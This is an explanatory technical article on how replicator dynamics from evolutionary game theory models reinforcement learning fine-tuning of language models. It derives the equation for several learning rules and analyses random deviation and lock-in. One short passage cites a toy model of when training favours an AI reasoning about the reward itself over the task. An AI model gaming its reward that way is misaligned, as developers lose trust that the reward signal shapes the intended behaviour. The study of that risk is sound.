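# When replicator dynamics faithfully predicts the outcomes of reinforcement learning fine-tuning

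## What are replicator dynamics, and what would it mean for them to predict fine-tuning?

Replicator dynamics is an equation from evolutionary game theory, the field that studies how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when some behaviours have higher payoffs than others. Under the equation, a behaviour's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average and shrinks when its payoff is below it. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) credits the equation to Taylor and Jonker (1978) and its name to Schuster and Sigmund (1983), and adds that it had appeared earlier in population genetics and in work on chemical networks.

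Researchers now use the replicator equation to describe reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a stage of language model training in which developers score a model's responses and adjust its weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model's possible responses correspond to the types, their probabilities to the population shares, and their scores to the payoffs. This resemblance is easy to overrate, because each fine-tuning algorithm has its own equation of motion, which may or may not be the replicator equation.

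### Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. This distribution is the model's policy. The network itself produces unnormalised scores, called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of option i. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one logit lowers the probability of every other option. A real model computes these probabilities once per token (a word or a piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that many implementations nevertheless treat the entire response as a single action. The simplest replicator models of fine-tuning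 do the same.

The reward is the number that scores a response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then supplies the scores. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the reward model as the environment in which the language model trains. Where answers can be checked, developers can instead score responses with a program or an answer key. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it usually uses a binary reward of 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails.

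Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, lay out the training loop. The algorithm draws several responses to a prompt from the current policy, scores them, works out how each compares with the others, and updates the weights. The comparison yields the advantage, which in its plain form is a response's reward minus the average reward under the current policy. (GRPO, a popular algorithm for RLVR, also divides by the standard deviation of the sampled rewards.) The update is a policy gradient step:

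Δθ = η × average over the samples of [advantage of y × ∇_θ log π(y | x)]

Here θ is the network's weights, η is the learning rate, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The gradient is the direction in weight space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. The update therefore moves the weights to make y more likely if its advantage is positive, and less likely if its advantage is negative. On average over many samples, the step moves the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward.

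### The equation and its solution

Write p_i for the share of type i and r_i for its payoff. The replicator equation is

dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄), where r̄ = Σ_j p_j r_j

The left side is the rate at which the type's share changes. The bracket is the difference between the type's payoff and the average payoff r̄, which is the plain advantage in reinforcement learning. The factor p_i in front means that a common type gains or loses share faster than a rare one with the same advantage. In a biological population, this happens because each individual leaves copies of itself, so a larger group leaves more copies.

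Dividing both sides by p_i gives the growth rate per head:

d(log p_i)/dt = r_i − r̄

Hofbauer and Sigmund start from this form, postulating that per-head growth equals excess payoff. They assume that the population is infinitely large, or else that the shares are expected values over many populations. It follows that adding the same constant to every payoff changes nothing, because the average rises by the same amount, and that doubling every payoff doubles the rate at which each share changes.

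In language model fine-tuning, the factor p_i comes from sampling rather than from individuals reproducing. A response with probability 0.10 makes up about a tenth of the samples and receives about a tenth of the updates. How each update changes the probabilities depends on the learning rule, so it differs between algorithms.

When the payoffs are constant, the equation has a simple solution. Take the per-head growth rates of two types i and j and subtract one from the other. The average r̄ cancels:

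d(log(p_i/p_j))/dt = r_i − r_j

The right side is a constant, so the ratio p_i/p_j grows or shrinks exponentially at the rate r_i − r_j. Since the shares must also sum to one,

p_i(t) = p_i(0) exp(r_i t) / Σ_j p_j(0) exp(r_j t)

Each type keeps its starting share, multiplied by an exponential in its payoff and then rescaled. Two types with equal payoffs have the same exponential factor, so the ratio between them never changes. A type that starts at zero stays at zero, since there is nothing for the exponential to multiply. (Softmax never produces an exact zero. The practical counterpart is a response so rare that training never samples it.) The average payoff, meanwhile, can only rise or stand still:

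dr̄/dt = Σ_i r_i p_i (r_i − r̄) = Σ_i p_i r_i² − r̄² = variance of the payoffs

Improvement is fastest when payoffs are widely spread across the population, and it stops once every surviving type earns the same.

This variance result is a special case of the Price equation, an identity from evolutionary biology that *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies to fine-tuning. For any fixed property of a response, such as whether it agrees with a hint in the prompt, an update changes the property's average by the covariance between the property and ω, the response's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Over a short time dt, the replicator equation gives ω = 1 + (r_i − r̄)dt, so if the property is the reward itself, the covariance is the variance of the reward times dt.

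Unlike replicator dynamics, the Price equation holds for every learning rule, because ω is calculated by comparing the policy before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on grade-school maths problems with GRPO and tracked 15 of its internal features. Their Price estimates of how each feature would change from one checkpoint to the next correlated at 0.98 with the changes they measured directly. The estimates were accurate, but each one needed the later checkpoint as an input, and Soubki and colleagues themselves call the equation an accounting mechanism, not a way to forecast. Replicator dynamics specifies ω before the update happens, so experiments can prove it wrong.

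### Fixed payoffs and payoffs that depend on the population

The exponential solution and the variance result both assume that a type's payoff doesn't depend on how common the type is. This is reasonable for a single prompt with a fixed answer key, because a correct proof gets a payoff of 1 whether the model gives it rarely or always. Hofbauer and Sigmund mention this case only in passing, as a one-player game that reduces to an optimisation problem.

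In most of evolutionary game theory, a type's payoff depends on which types it meets. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through the standard example, in which hawks and doves contest a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight, and each expects −1 after counting injuries. A hawk that meets a dove gets 2 and the dove gets nothing, while two doves get 1 each. If a fraction h of the population are hawks, a hawk earns 2 − 3h on average and a dove earns 1 − h. Hawks do better than doves when they are rare and worse when they are common, so under the replicator equation the population moves to an even split, where both types earn 0.5. If the population starts with almost no hawks, selection lowers its average payoff from nearly 1 to 0.5. In other games the shares never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, they circle the even three-way split indefinitely,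 and the product of the three shares stays constant.

When payoffs depend on the population, extinct types still cannot return, and two types whose payoffs stay equal still keep a constant ratio. The average payoff r̄ can fall, however, because its rate of change gains an extra term from the changing payoffs. Payoffs stop being fixed in fine-tuning when, for example, several models train against one another or developers retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses.

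### Three responses to one prompt

A small example makes the predictions concrete. Suppose that a model has three possible responses to a maths problem. Response A reaches the right answer by a standard method, B reaches it by an unusual method, and C is wrong. The answer key gives A and B a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. The average reward at the start is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70, and the replicator equation gives the following:

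| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability at the start | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Advantage at the start | +0.30 | +0.30 | −0.70 |
| Velocity at the start | +0.18 | +0.03 | −0.21 |
| Probability at t = 1 | 0.740 | 0.123 | 0.136 |
| Probability at t = 3 | 0.839 | 0.140 | 0.021 |
| Probability in the limit | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0 |

A and B have the same advantage, so their probabilities grow by the same percentage. A gains probability six times as fast because it starts six times as large, and it stays six times as likely as B throughout. The average reward initially rises by 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21 per unit of time, which equals the variance of the rewards, 0.70 × 0.30.

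A policy earns an average reward of 1 whether it always answers A, always answers B, or mixes them in any proportion. Maximising reward requires eliminating C, but it does not determine how C's former probability is divided between A and B. That division, and so the final six-to-one split, depends on where the policy started and on the rule used to update it. This makes the ratio of A to B a much more sensitive test of the replicator equation than accuracy is.

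### Outcome, path and timing

A model of training can agree with a real run on the outcome, the path or the timing. The outcome is the final policy. The path is the series of policies that training passes through, regardless of speed. In the example, the path is a straight line in the space of the three probabilities, along which the probability of C falls while the probabilities of A and B keep the same ratio. The timing is how long each stretch of the path takes.

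The t in the equation does not count training steps, so it has to be converted to steps using a constant that is either derived from the learning rate or fitted to the run. Using one constant is fair, because the equation then predicts the timing of the rest of the run. For example, after C has become rare, each further unit of time should cut its probability by a factor of about 2.7. If each stretch of training needs a new constant, the equation has got the timing wrong.

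Replicator dynamics can predict the path correctly but the timing incorrectly when the learning rule multiplies all the replicator velocities by a common factor that changes during training. If that factor shrinks as C becomes rare, the policy moves along the same straight line towards the same endpoint, but more slowly.

The replicator equation can also predict the broad outcome of training that follows different dynamics. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) compares two kinds of gradient ascent on a set of options with fixed rewards. Natural gradient ascent, which measures the size of a step by the change in the probabilities, gives the replicator equation. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits gives what the paper calls a "warped" version. Both eventually put all the probability on the options with the highest reward, but under the ordinary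 gradient the ratios among those options drift. In the three-response example, C disappears under both methods, but A does not stay six times as likely as B under the ordinary gradient. The replicator equation therefore predicts the final accuracy of ordinary gradient ascent correctly, but not the final mix of correct answers.

A run can also match the replicator equation early and diverge from it later. For example, a penalty on distance from the starting model has no effect at the start, when the distance is zero, but matters more as the policy moves away.

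The level of detail also affects what an experiment can test. Recording only the share of correct answers reduces the policy to one number between 0 and 1. Every rule that steadily raises that number takes it through the same values in the same order, so an accuracy curve can test the outcome and the timing but not the path. Testing the path requires at least three types, or a count of how often each kind of correct answer appears.

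### Who uses the analogy

Rad and colleagues use replicator dynamics to study verifiers that make mistakes. They group responses into recurring modes of reasoning, liken GRPO to natural selection among those modes, and ask whether errors in the reward only slow learning or reverse its direction. Their terms for these two effects, "rate" and "fate", are close to timing and outcome as defined here.

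Work on the diversity of reasoning depends more on the path. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies how RLVR can collapse a model's repertoire of strategies, and derives "replicator-like dynamics" for the individual chains of reasoning within a strategy. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) studies a similar problem without the equation. It tracks the total probability of each distinct way of being correct, which is the same quantity as the shares of A and B, and looks for the source of the imbalance that develops among them.

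AI safety researchers are mostly interested in the outcome. The essay *Physics of RL* builds a toy model, which its author says "sort of looks like classic replicator dynamics", to explore when training will favour reasoning about the reward itself over reasoning about the task. In this model, the types are patterns of thought, the payoffs change as the AI's skills improve, and learning in one environment carries over into others. The author warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments on small language models to test which ones hold. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the broader idea of selection to an AI's motives, without giving an equation for how they change.

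## Which learning rules have replicator dynamics as their exact limit?

Whether the replicator equation predicts a training run depends first on the update rule. Four well-studied rules have the equation as their exact limit as the step size η shrinks to zero: Cross learning, exponential weights, the natural policy gradient and the proximal KL step. Each derivation below assumes that the policy is a table with a separate adjustable number for every type, rather than a neural network.

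### Cross learning

The economist John Cross published this rule in 1973 as a model of economic behaviour. It adjusts the probabilities directly, without logits. The learner draws an option according to its current probabilities, receives a reward r between 0 and 1, and then changes every probability. Zhang, Stella and Barreiro Gomez (2025), in *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics*, write the update case by case:

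p_i ← p_i + η r (1 − p_i), if the learner drew option i

p_i ← p_i − η r p_i, if the learner drew any other option

The policy moves a fraction ηr of the way towards always choosing the option it has just tried, so a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

To find the average change in p_i, weight each case by its probability. The learner draws option i with probability p_i, and draws each other option j with probability p_j:

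average change in p_i = p_i × η r_i (1 − p_i) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j × η r_j p_i

= η p_i (r_i − p_i r_i − Σ_{j≠i} p_j r_j)

= η p_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator velocity multiplied by the step size, and the equality holds for every η. The average reward r̄ appears in the result, although the learner never calculates it, because each rewarded draw shrinks all the probabilities by the same fraction ηr, which averages ηr̄. The update then adds the total amount removed to the probability of the option drawn.

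In the earlier example, responses A, B and C start with probabilities 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30, and only A and B earn a reward. With η = 0.1, drawing A raises its probability to 0.64, drawing B lowers A's probability to 0.54, and drawing C leaves it at 0.60. The average change is 0.60 × 0.04 − 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.018, which is η times A's replicator velocity of 0.18.

A single run still varies randomly from draw to draw, so the average alone does not prove that the run follows the replicator curve. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) applied a version of Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller's psychological theory from the 1950s to players learning in a game, and proved that it converges to replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. Garrido-Merchán states the theorem with three qualifications: the step size η goes to zero, one unit of replicator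 time corresponds to 1/η steps, and the convergence holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time.

The randomness averages out, as it does over many coin tosses. In one unit of time the learner takes 1/η steps, each with an average change of order η, so the average changes add up to order 1. The random part of each step has a variance of order η², so the total variance is of order η, which vanishes as η goes to zero.

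Restricting rewards to between 0 and 1 keeps the probabilities valid. If C earned −1 in the example and the step were 0.5, one draw of C would take its probability from 0.30 to 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.70 = −0.05. A learner that can receive negative rewards therefore needs a different formula for them, and the choice of formula can change the limit. In the working-paper version, Börgers and Sarin give conditions under which the learning model has the replicator limit. When those conditions fail, the replicator process is still an important part of the limit, but the limit also includes a second effect, which they call "probability matching".

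A case with two options shows how such an effect can arise. Suppose that option 1 succeeds 70% of the time and option 2 succeeds 30% of the time. After a success the learner applies Cross's update with r = 1. After a failure it cuts the probability of the option it tried by a fraction η and gives the difference to the other option. The average change in p_1, divided by η, is

p_1 p_2 (0.7 − 0.3) + 0.7 p_2² − 0.3 p_1²

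The first term is the replicator velocity, which on its own would take p_1 to 1. The other two terms come from the response to failures. The whole expression simplifies to 0.7 p_2 − 0.3 p_1, which is zero when p_1 = 0.7, so the replicator equation gets even the outcome wrong here. The learner ends up choosing option 1 as often as that option succeeds, and earns 0.58 on average instead of the 0.70 it would earn by always choosing option 1.

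The limit changes only when the learner uses a different formula for losses than for gains. Negative scores alone do not cause this problem, which matters for fine-tuning because below-average responses have negative advantages. Subtracting a constant b from every reward in Cross's update does not affect the average change, because the extra term is proportional to p_i(1 − p_i) − Σ_{j≠i} p_j p_i, which is zero.

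### Exponential weights

Computer scientists developed exponential weights, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights, for repeated decisions in which the payoffs may change at every round. The learner keeps a running score for each option, adds η r_i to the score of option i at every step, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. The scores are therefore logits. Adding η r_i to a logit multiplies the corresponding exponential by exp(η r_i), so the new probability is

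p_i′ = p_i exp(η r_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(η r_j)

For a small step, exp(η r_i) is 1 + η r_i plus terms of order η². The denominator is then 1 + η r̄, again up to order η², and dividing by it is nearly the same as multiplying by 1 − η r̄. As Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, the update becomes

p_i′ = p_i (1 + η r_i)(1 − η r̄) + O(η²) = p_i + η p_i (r_i − r̄) + O(η²)

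Subtracting p_i, dividing by η and letting η go to zero gives the replicator equation.

When payoffs are fixed, exponential weights match the replicator equation exactly at any step size. After n steps of size η, each option's starting probability is multiplied by exp(nη r_i) before normalization, the same factor as in the replicator solution at time t = nη. In the three-response example, one step with η = 1 gives the replicator values at t = 1. Step size affects the match only when payoffs change between steps. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos show that exponential weights with large steps can then behave chaotically in games where the replicator equation converges.

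Exponential weights uses the payoff of every option at every step, but training a language model provides rewards only for the responses it samples. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2014), in *Learning in Games via Reinforcement and Regularization*, describe the standard remedy, which is to divide the sampled option's reward by its probability and leave the other scores unchanged. Option i then receives r_i/p_i with probability p_i, so it receives r_i on average. The division compensates for how seldom a rare option's score is updated, but it also makes the updates very uneven. For example, a response with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 1 gains 1,000η when it is sampled and nothing on other steps.

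If the learner leaves out the division, the score of option i grows at an average rate of p_i r_i, and the softmax function then produces a different equation. Whether this matters depends on how the learner turns scores into probabilities. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm discuss a model by Ido Erev and Alvin Roth in which the learner adds each positive payoff to the score of the option it chose, without dividing, and then sets the probabilities in proportion to the scores themselves instead of their exponentials. Writing Y for the total of the scores, this gives

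dp_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄) / Y

The common factor 1/Y changes the timing but not the path, and it shrinks as rewards accumulate. Once nearly every draw earns a reward of 1, Y grows by about 1 per unit of time, so each unit of replicator time takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

### Natural policy gradient

A change of 0.1 in one logit may alter the policy a great deal or hardly at all, which is why the natural policy gradient measures its steps in probabilities. It does so by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which records how sensitive the distribution is to each parameter:

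Δz = η F† ∇_z r̄

The dagger marks a pseudoinverse. F has no ordinary inverse here, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

*Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence* (2022) computes F for a softmax table entry by entry. The diagonal entries are p_i(1 − p_i), and the entries off the diagonal are −p_i p_j. In matrix form,

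F = J(p) = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying J(p) by the list of rewards r gives, in position i,

p_i r_i − p_i Σ_j p_j r_j = p_i (r_i − r̄)

This expression is also the ordinary gradient of the expected reward with respect to logit i, so ∇_z r̄ = J(p) r. The natural gradient multiplies it by the pseudoinverse of the same matrix. The two matrices cancel, apart from a constant c that is the same for every logit:

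Δz_i = η r_i + c

The constant has no effect on the probabilities. What remains is the exponential weights update, and its small-step limit is the replicator equation.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves the corresponding result for problems with many states, where the learner has a separate table for each state and the advantage replaces the reward. The Fisher matrix also cancels the effect of how often the learner visits each state. If a model had a separate table for every prompt, its policy for a prompt that made up 1% of the training data would therefore change as fast as its policy for one that made up half. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same multiplicative form for problems in which later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The payoff there is the expected total reward after an action if the learner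 continues with its current policy. Treating each token as a type therefore makes the payoffs change during training even when the answer key is fixed, because the value of a first token depends on how well the model continues.

A neural network has no such tables, but an algorithm can still take the natural gradient through the softmax and the ordinary gradient through the rest of the network, as *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) does. If a table replaces the network, this update produces the same policies as a standard discrete-time version of the replicator equation.

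### The proximal KL step

Many reinforcement learning methods limit how far the policy can move in one update. The proximal KL step does this with a penalty. From the current policy p, it moves to the policy q that maximises

Σ_i q_i r_i − (1/η) KL(q ‖ p), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σ_i q_i log(q_i/p_i)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero when q equals p and grows as they differ. A small η makes any movement expensive.

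The probabilities must sum to one, so the solution uses a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to q_i equal to λ gives

r_i − (1/η)(log(q_i/p_i) + 1) = λ

Solving for q_i, and choosing λ so that the total is one, gives

q_i = p_i exp(η r_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(η r_j)

This is exponential weights again, with no approximation. Rad and colleagues use the result to connect replicator dynamics with KL-regularised updates in RLVR, and they list several of its properties. An algorithm that caps the divergence instead of penalising it makes the same kind of update, with η set by the cap. And whatever the value of η, an exact step cannot lower the average reward, because

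η × (increase in average reward) = KL(q ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ q)

and neither divergence can be negative.

The penalty does not hold the policy near its starting point, because p is the previous policy and moves along with training. With fixed rewards, ten steps of size 0.1 have the same result as one step of size 1. (A penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy adds a permanent pull and leads to a different equation.)

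### The geometry behind the four rules

The same matrix J(p) appears in all four derivations. For the three responses, it is

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| B | −0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| C | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0.21 |

Multiplying the matrix by the rewards (1, 1, 0) adds its first two columns, giving the replicator velocities 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. Each row and each column sums to zero, so the total probability stays constant whatever the rewards are.

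Rad and colleagues explain why J(p) turns up so often. It converts small changes in logits into changes in probabilities, because it is the matrix of derivatives of the softmax function. It is also the inverse of a particular way of measuring distance between policies, the Shahshahani metric, provided that one considers only changes that sum to zero. Under this metric, a small change v in the probabilities has squared length

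Σ_i v_i² / p_i

Because the metric divides by p_i, the same change in probability has a greater length for a rarer type. B is six times rarer than A, so changing B's probability by 0.01 has six times the squared length of changing A's by 0.01. Shahshahani introduced the metric in genetics, and statisticians know it as the Fisher metric. *Higher coordination with less control* (2009), which derives a learning rule for robots from it, notes that the two names refer to the same metric.

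The replicator equation is steepest ascent on the average reward under this metric. To see this, choose the velocity v that maximises reward gained minus a cost for movement, with the v_i summing to zero:

Σ_i r_i v_i − ½ Σ_i v_i² / p_i

Setting the derivative with respect to v_i equal to a multiplier λ gives r_i − v_i/p_i = λ, so v_i = p_i(r_i − λ). The velocities must sum to zero, so λ = r̄, which gives the replicator equation v_i = p_i(r_i − r̄).

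This also explains why such different rules agree. For a small change v, KL(p + v ‖ p) is approximately ½ Σ_i v_i²/p_i, so the proximal KL step solves nearly the same problem. The natural policy gradient uses the Fisher metric by definition, and exponential weights makes the same update as both. Cross learning uses no explicit metric, but its random steps average to η J(p) r.

### What other regularisers do

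A different measure of distance leads to a different equation. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm study a whole family of rules in which the learner adds up the payoffs of each option in a score y_i and then chooses the policy p that maximises

Σ_i p_i y_i − h(p)

Here h is a regulariser, a penalty that stops the learner from immediately putting all its probability on the leading option. If h is the negative entropy, Σ_i p_i log p_i, the best policy is the softmax of the scores, and the rule is exponential weights in continuous time.

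Suppose more generally that h is a sum of separate terms θ(p_i). At the best policy, y_i − θ′(p_i) is the same number μ for every option that still has some probability. Differentiating with respect to time, and using dy_i/dt = r_i, gives

dp_i/dt = (r_i − dμ/dt) / θ″(p_i)

The curvature θ″ of the penalty therefore determines how strongly a type's velocity depends on its own share. For the entropy, θ″(p_i) = 1/p_i, which produces the single factor p_i in the replicator equation. For a quadratic penalty the curvature is constant, and the factor disappears. For a logarithmic penalty the curvature is 1/p_i², and the factor becomes p_i². Applied to the three responses, these penalties give the following results:

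| Penalty h | Velocity of type i | How C disappears | Final shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ p_i log p_i | p_i (r_i − r̄) | exponentially | 0.857 and 0.143 |
| ½ Σ p_i² | r_i minus the unweighted mean reward of the surviving types | completely, at t = 0.45 | 0.750 and 0.250 |
| −Σ log p_i | p_i² (r_i − mean reward weighted by p_j²) | roughly as 1/t | 0.894 and 0.106 |

All three rules eliminate C, and Mertikopoulos and Sandholm prove that every rule in their family eliminates an option that does worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. At one extreme C disappears in finite time, and at the other it declines slowly. The final ratio of correct answers also varies, from three As for every B to more than eight, and only the entropy rule preserves the original ratio of six to one.

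### The conditions for an exact limit

The derivations rely on five conditions:

- Each type has its own entry in a table, so the learner can change one type's logit without changing the others. Shared parameters can reverse the effect of an update. *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates* (2026) studies right-or-wrong rewards in which each response also carries a fixed positive weight. With separate tables, the natural-gradient form of this update never lowers the expected reward to first order. When one parameter controls all the probabilities, the same weighted update can lower it.

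- The payoff signal is unbiased: averaged over the sampling, the learner's estimate for each type equals that type's true payoff. An error that is the same for every type cancels out. An error that favours some types over others leaves the form of the equation intact but makes the policy climb the wrong payoffs.

- The step size goes to zero, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Exponential weights with full knowledge of fixed payoffs is the exception, since it lands on the replicator curve at any step size.

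- The time window is finite, and stays fixed while the step shrinks. The theorem does not cover a run that continues forever with a fixed step. In the three-response example, such a run of Cross learning eventually settles on A alone or B alone, whereas the replicator equation keeps both.

- The strength of the update does not carry a second factor of the type's own probability. In a softmax policy, one factor of p_i always enters when logits change into probabilities, so the logits themselves must move at the rate r_i, up to a shared constant. Under ordinary gradient ascent, logit i moves at the rate p_i(r_i − r̄), as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* derives, and the extra p_i slows rare types down twice.

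## How far does a finite, random training run stray from the limit?

A real training run takes finite steps and learns from a limited number of sampled responses. The replicator limit describes the average motion of such a run when the steps are vanishingly small. How closely a single run follows this limit depends on the step size, the length of the run and the difference in reward between the options. Some learning rules whose exact limit is the replicator equation can still settle permanently on the wrong answer.

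### The theorem behind "in the limit"

A sampled learning rule with step size η has the form

X_{n+1} = X_n + η f(X_n) + η ξ_n

Here X_n is the policy after n updates, f is the average motion (for Cross learning, the replicator velocity), and ξ_n is the random part, which averages to zero at every step. Stochastic approximation, the branch of probability theory that studies such processes, compares X_n with the solution x(t) of the equation dx/dt = f(x). If f is smooth and the noise is bounded, then for any fixed time T and any tolerance δ,

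P( |X_n − x(nη)| > δ for some n ≤ T/η ) → 0 as η → 0

The run deviates from the curve for two reasons. First, noise accumulates. Its variance is of order η, the step size, per unit of time, so after a time T the typical error is of order √(ηT). Second, once the run has left the curve, its velocity can differ from the curve's, which can make the error grow. If velocities at neighbouring points differ by at most L times the distance between them, this multiplies the error by at most e^{LT}. The typical deviation is therefore at most of order √(ηT) × e^{LT}. For a fixed T, this bound is proportional to the square root of η, so halving it takes a step size four times smaller and four times as many steps.

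Suppose a Cross learner starts with equal probabilities on two actions whose rewards are both about 1 and differ by 0.1. The replicator equation raises the log-odds of the better action by 0.1 per unit of time, so its probability reaches 0.73 at t = 10 and 0.99 at t = 46. With a step size of η = 0.01, the learner reaches t = 10 after 1,000 updates. Linearising the random update around the replicator curve gives that probability a standard deviation of about 0.13 at t = 10, so 0.6 and 0.86 would both be ordinary results. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.013 would require a step size of 0.0001 and 100,000 updates.

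The bound grows with T, so it is useless for a run that continues forever with a fixed η. A random run can also approach the corner of the policy space where the worse action has all the probability, whereas a replicator curve that starts from a mixed policy never does. Both the average motion and the noise vanish at every corner, so a policy that reaches one stays there.

### The chance of locking in to the worse action

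In the two-action example, the probability x of the better action never falls on average and cannot exceed 1, so it must converge. It can only converge to a point where the noise is zero, which is either x = 0 or x = 1. The population geneticist Motoo Kimura solved the corresponding problem for genes in 1962, using a diffusion approximation that treats many small random steps as continuous random motion.

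The calculation needs the mean and the variance of one step. Treating both payoffs as 1 when computing the noise, x rises by η(1 − x) with probability x and falls by ηx with probability 1 − x. This gives

mean change: m(x) = 0.1 η x(1 − x)

variance: v(x) = η² x(1 − x)

Let u(x) be the chance of ending on the better action from a current probability of x. One more step cannot change this chance on average, because u already allows for everything that may happen later. To second order in the step, this means

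m(x) u′(x) + ½ v(x) u″(x) = 0

The factor x(1 − x) cancels, leaving u″/u′ = −k with k = 0.2/η. The boundary conditions are u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, so the solution is Kimura's formula:

u(x) = (1 − e^{−kx}) / (1 − e^{−k})

Starting from x = ½, the chance of ending on the worse action is 1 − u(½) = 1/(1 + e^{k/2}) = 1/(1 + e^{0.1/η}):

| Step η | 0.1/η | Chance of locking in to the worse action | Updates for the replicator curve to reach 0.99 |
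|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 27% | 460 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 12% | 920 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.7% | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.005% | 4,600 |

Using payoffs of exactly 1 and 0.9 in the noise lowers the first figure to about 25% and the last to about 0.0025%. The real steps are discrete, which adds another small error.

The risk of the wrong outcome falls exponentially as the ratio of the payoff gap to the step size grows, whereas the error along the path falls only as the square root of the step size. With a payoff gap of 0.1 and η = 0.01, the replicator equation therefore predicts the outcome almost perfectly, though it predicts the middle of any one run poorly. With a payoff gap of 0.01, the same step size would give a 27% chance of the wrong outcome.

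### Which rules can lock in

Cross learning never takes the better action's probability all the way to zero in finite time. It locks in because the probability can shrink so fast that the learner never draws the action again. With η = 0.1 and a payoff of 0.9, each draw of the worse action multiplies the better action's probability by 0.91. From even odds, the chance that the learner draws the worse action every single time, forever, is

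(1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.5 × 0.91)(1 − 0.5 × 0.91²) … ≈ 0.0015

The product is above zero because the better action's probabilities along this losing streak add up to a finite number, about 5.6. If the sum were infinite, the product would be zero, and the learner would be certain to try the better action again.

Economists established these results for models of how people learn. *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* (Hopkins and Posch, 2003) reports that Brian Arthur showed in 1993 that a learner with a constant step has a positive probability of converging to any suboptimal action. *Reinforcement Learning and the Power Law of Practice* (Ianni, 2002) notes that Börgers and Sarin's model can likewise reach any pure action from any mixed starting point.

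Step sizes that shrink over time can remove the problem. In the Erev–Roth model of accumulated payoffs, the effective step size falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds. Alan Beggs proved in 2002 that this learner cannot converge to a suboptimal action when it is the only decision-maker. Hopkins and Posch extended the result to games, showing that the model cannot converge to a point where some player would gain by switching strategy.

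The proof took some care because two standard theorems do not apply at the corners. One requires the best action to attract every starting point, but a learner that starts at the wrong corner stays there. The other rules out convergence to an unstable point only if noise pushes the process in every direction, and there is no noise at a corner. Hopkins and Posch note that several earlier papers relied on these theorems where they did not apply, although the papers' conclusions were essentially correct.

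A step proportional to 1/n is not always enough, either. Arthur's variant of the model has a step of 1/(Cn), where C is a constant. Hopkins and Posch show that when one action always gives a reward of 2 and the other always gives 1, this learner can settle on the worse action if C is below 1. While the learner keeps drawing an action with reward r, the other action's probability falls as n^{−r/C}. The sum of these probabilities is finite exactly when C is less than r, and the worse action has r = 1, so the threshold is 1.

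The same test separates the main learning rules. The table takes two actions and a long streak of n draws of the worse one, which pays r:

| Rule | Better action's probability after the streak | Sum over an endless streak | Can it settle on the worse action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross learning, fixed step | falls as (1 − ηr)^n | finite | yes |
| Arthur's rule, step 1/(Cn) | falls as n^{−r/C} | finite if C < r | yes, if C < r |
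| Erev–Roth | falls as 1/n | infinite | no |
| Sampled natural policy gradient, fixed step | falls at least as fast as e^{−ηrn} | finite | yes |
| Softmax stochastic gradient, fixed step | falls as 1/(2ηrn) | infinite | no |

An infinite sum shows only that the learner will try the better action again. The "no" entries also rely on convergence theorems.

With shrinking steps, a run can follow the replicator curve indefinitely. Ianni proves this for a model of the Erev–Roth type when the replicator path converges exponentially fast, as it does near a strict equilibrium (one where each player would lose by switching). The probability that the whole remaining run stays near the curve gets closer to 1 the later the comparison begins. Fine-tuning rarely shrinks its steps this way. GRPO runs typically lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, which is close to constant over short stretches,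 so the results for constant steps are more relevant.

### Why softmax stochastic gradient recovers

In reinforcement learning, a problem with a fixed set of actions and noisy rewards is called a bandit. Softmax stochastic gradient samples one action, observes its reward R and changes the logits as follows:

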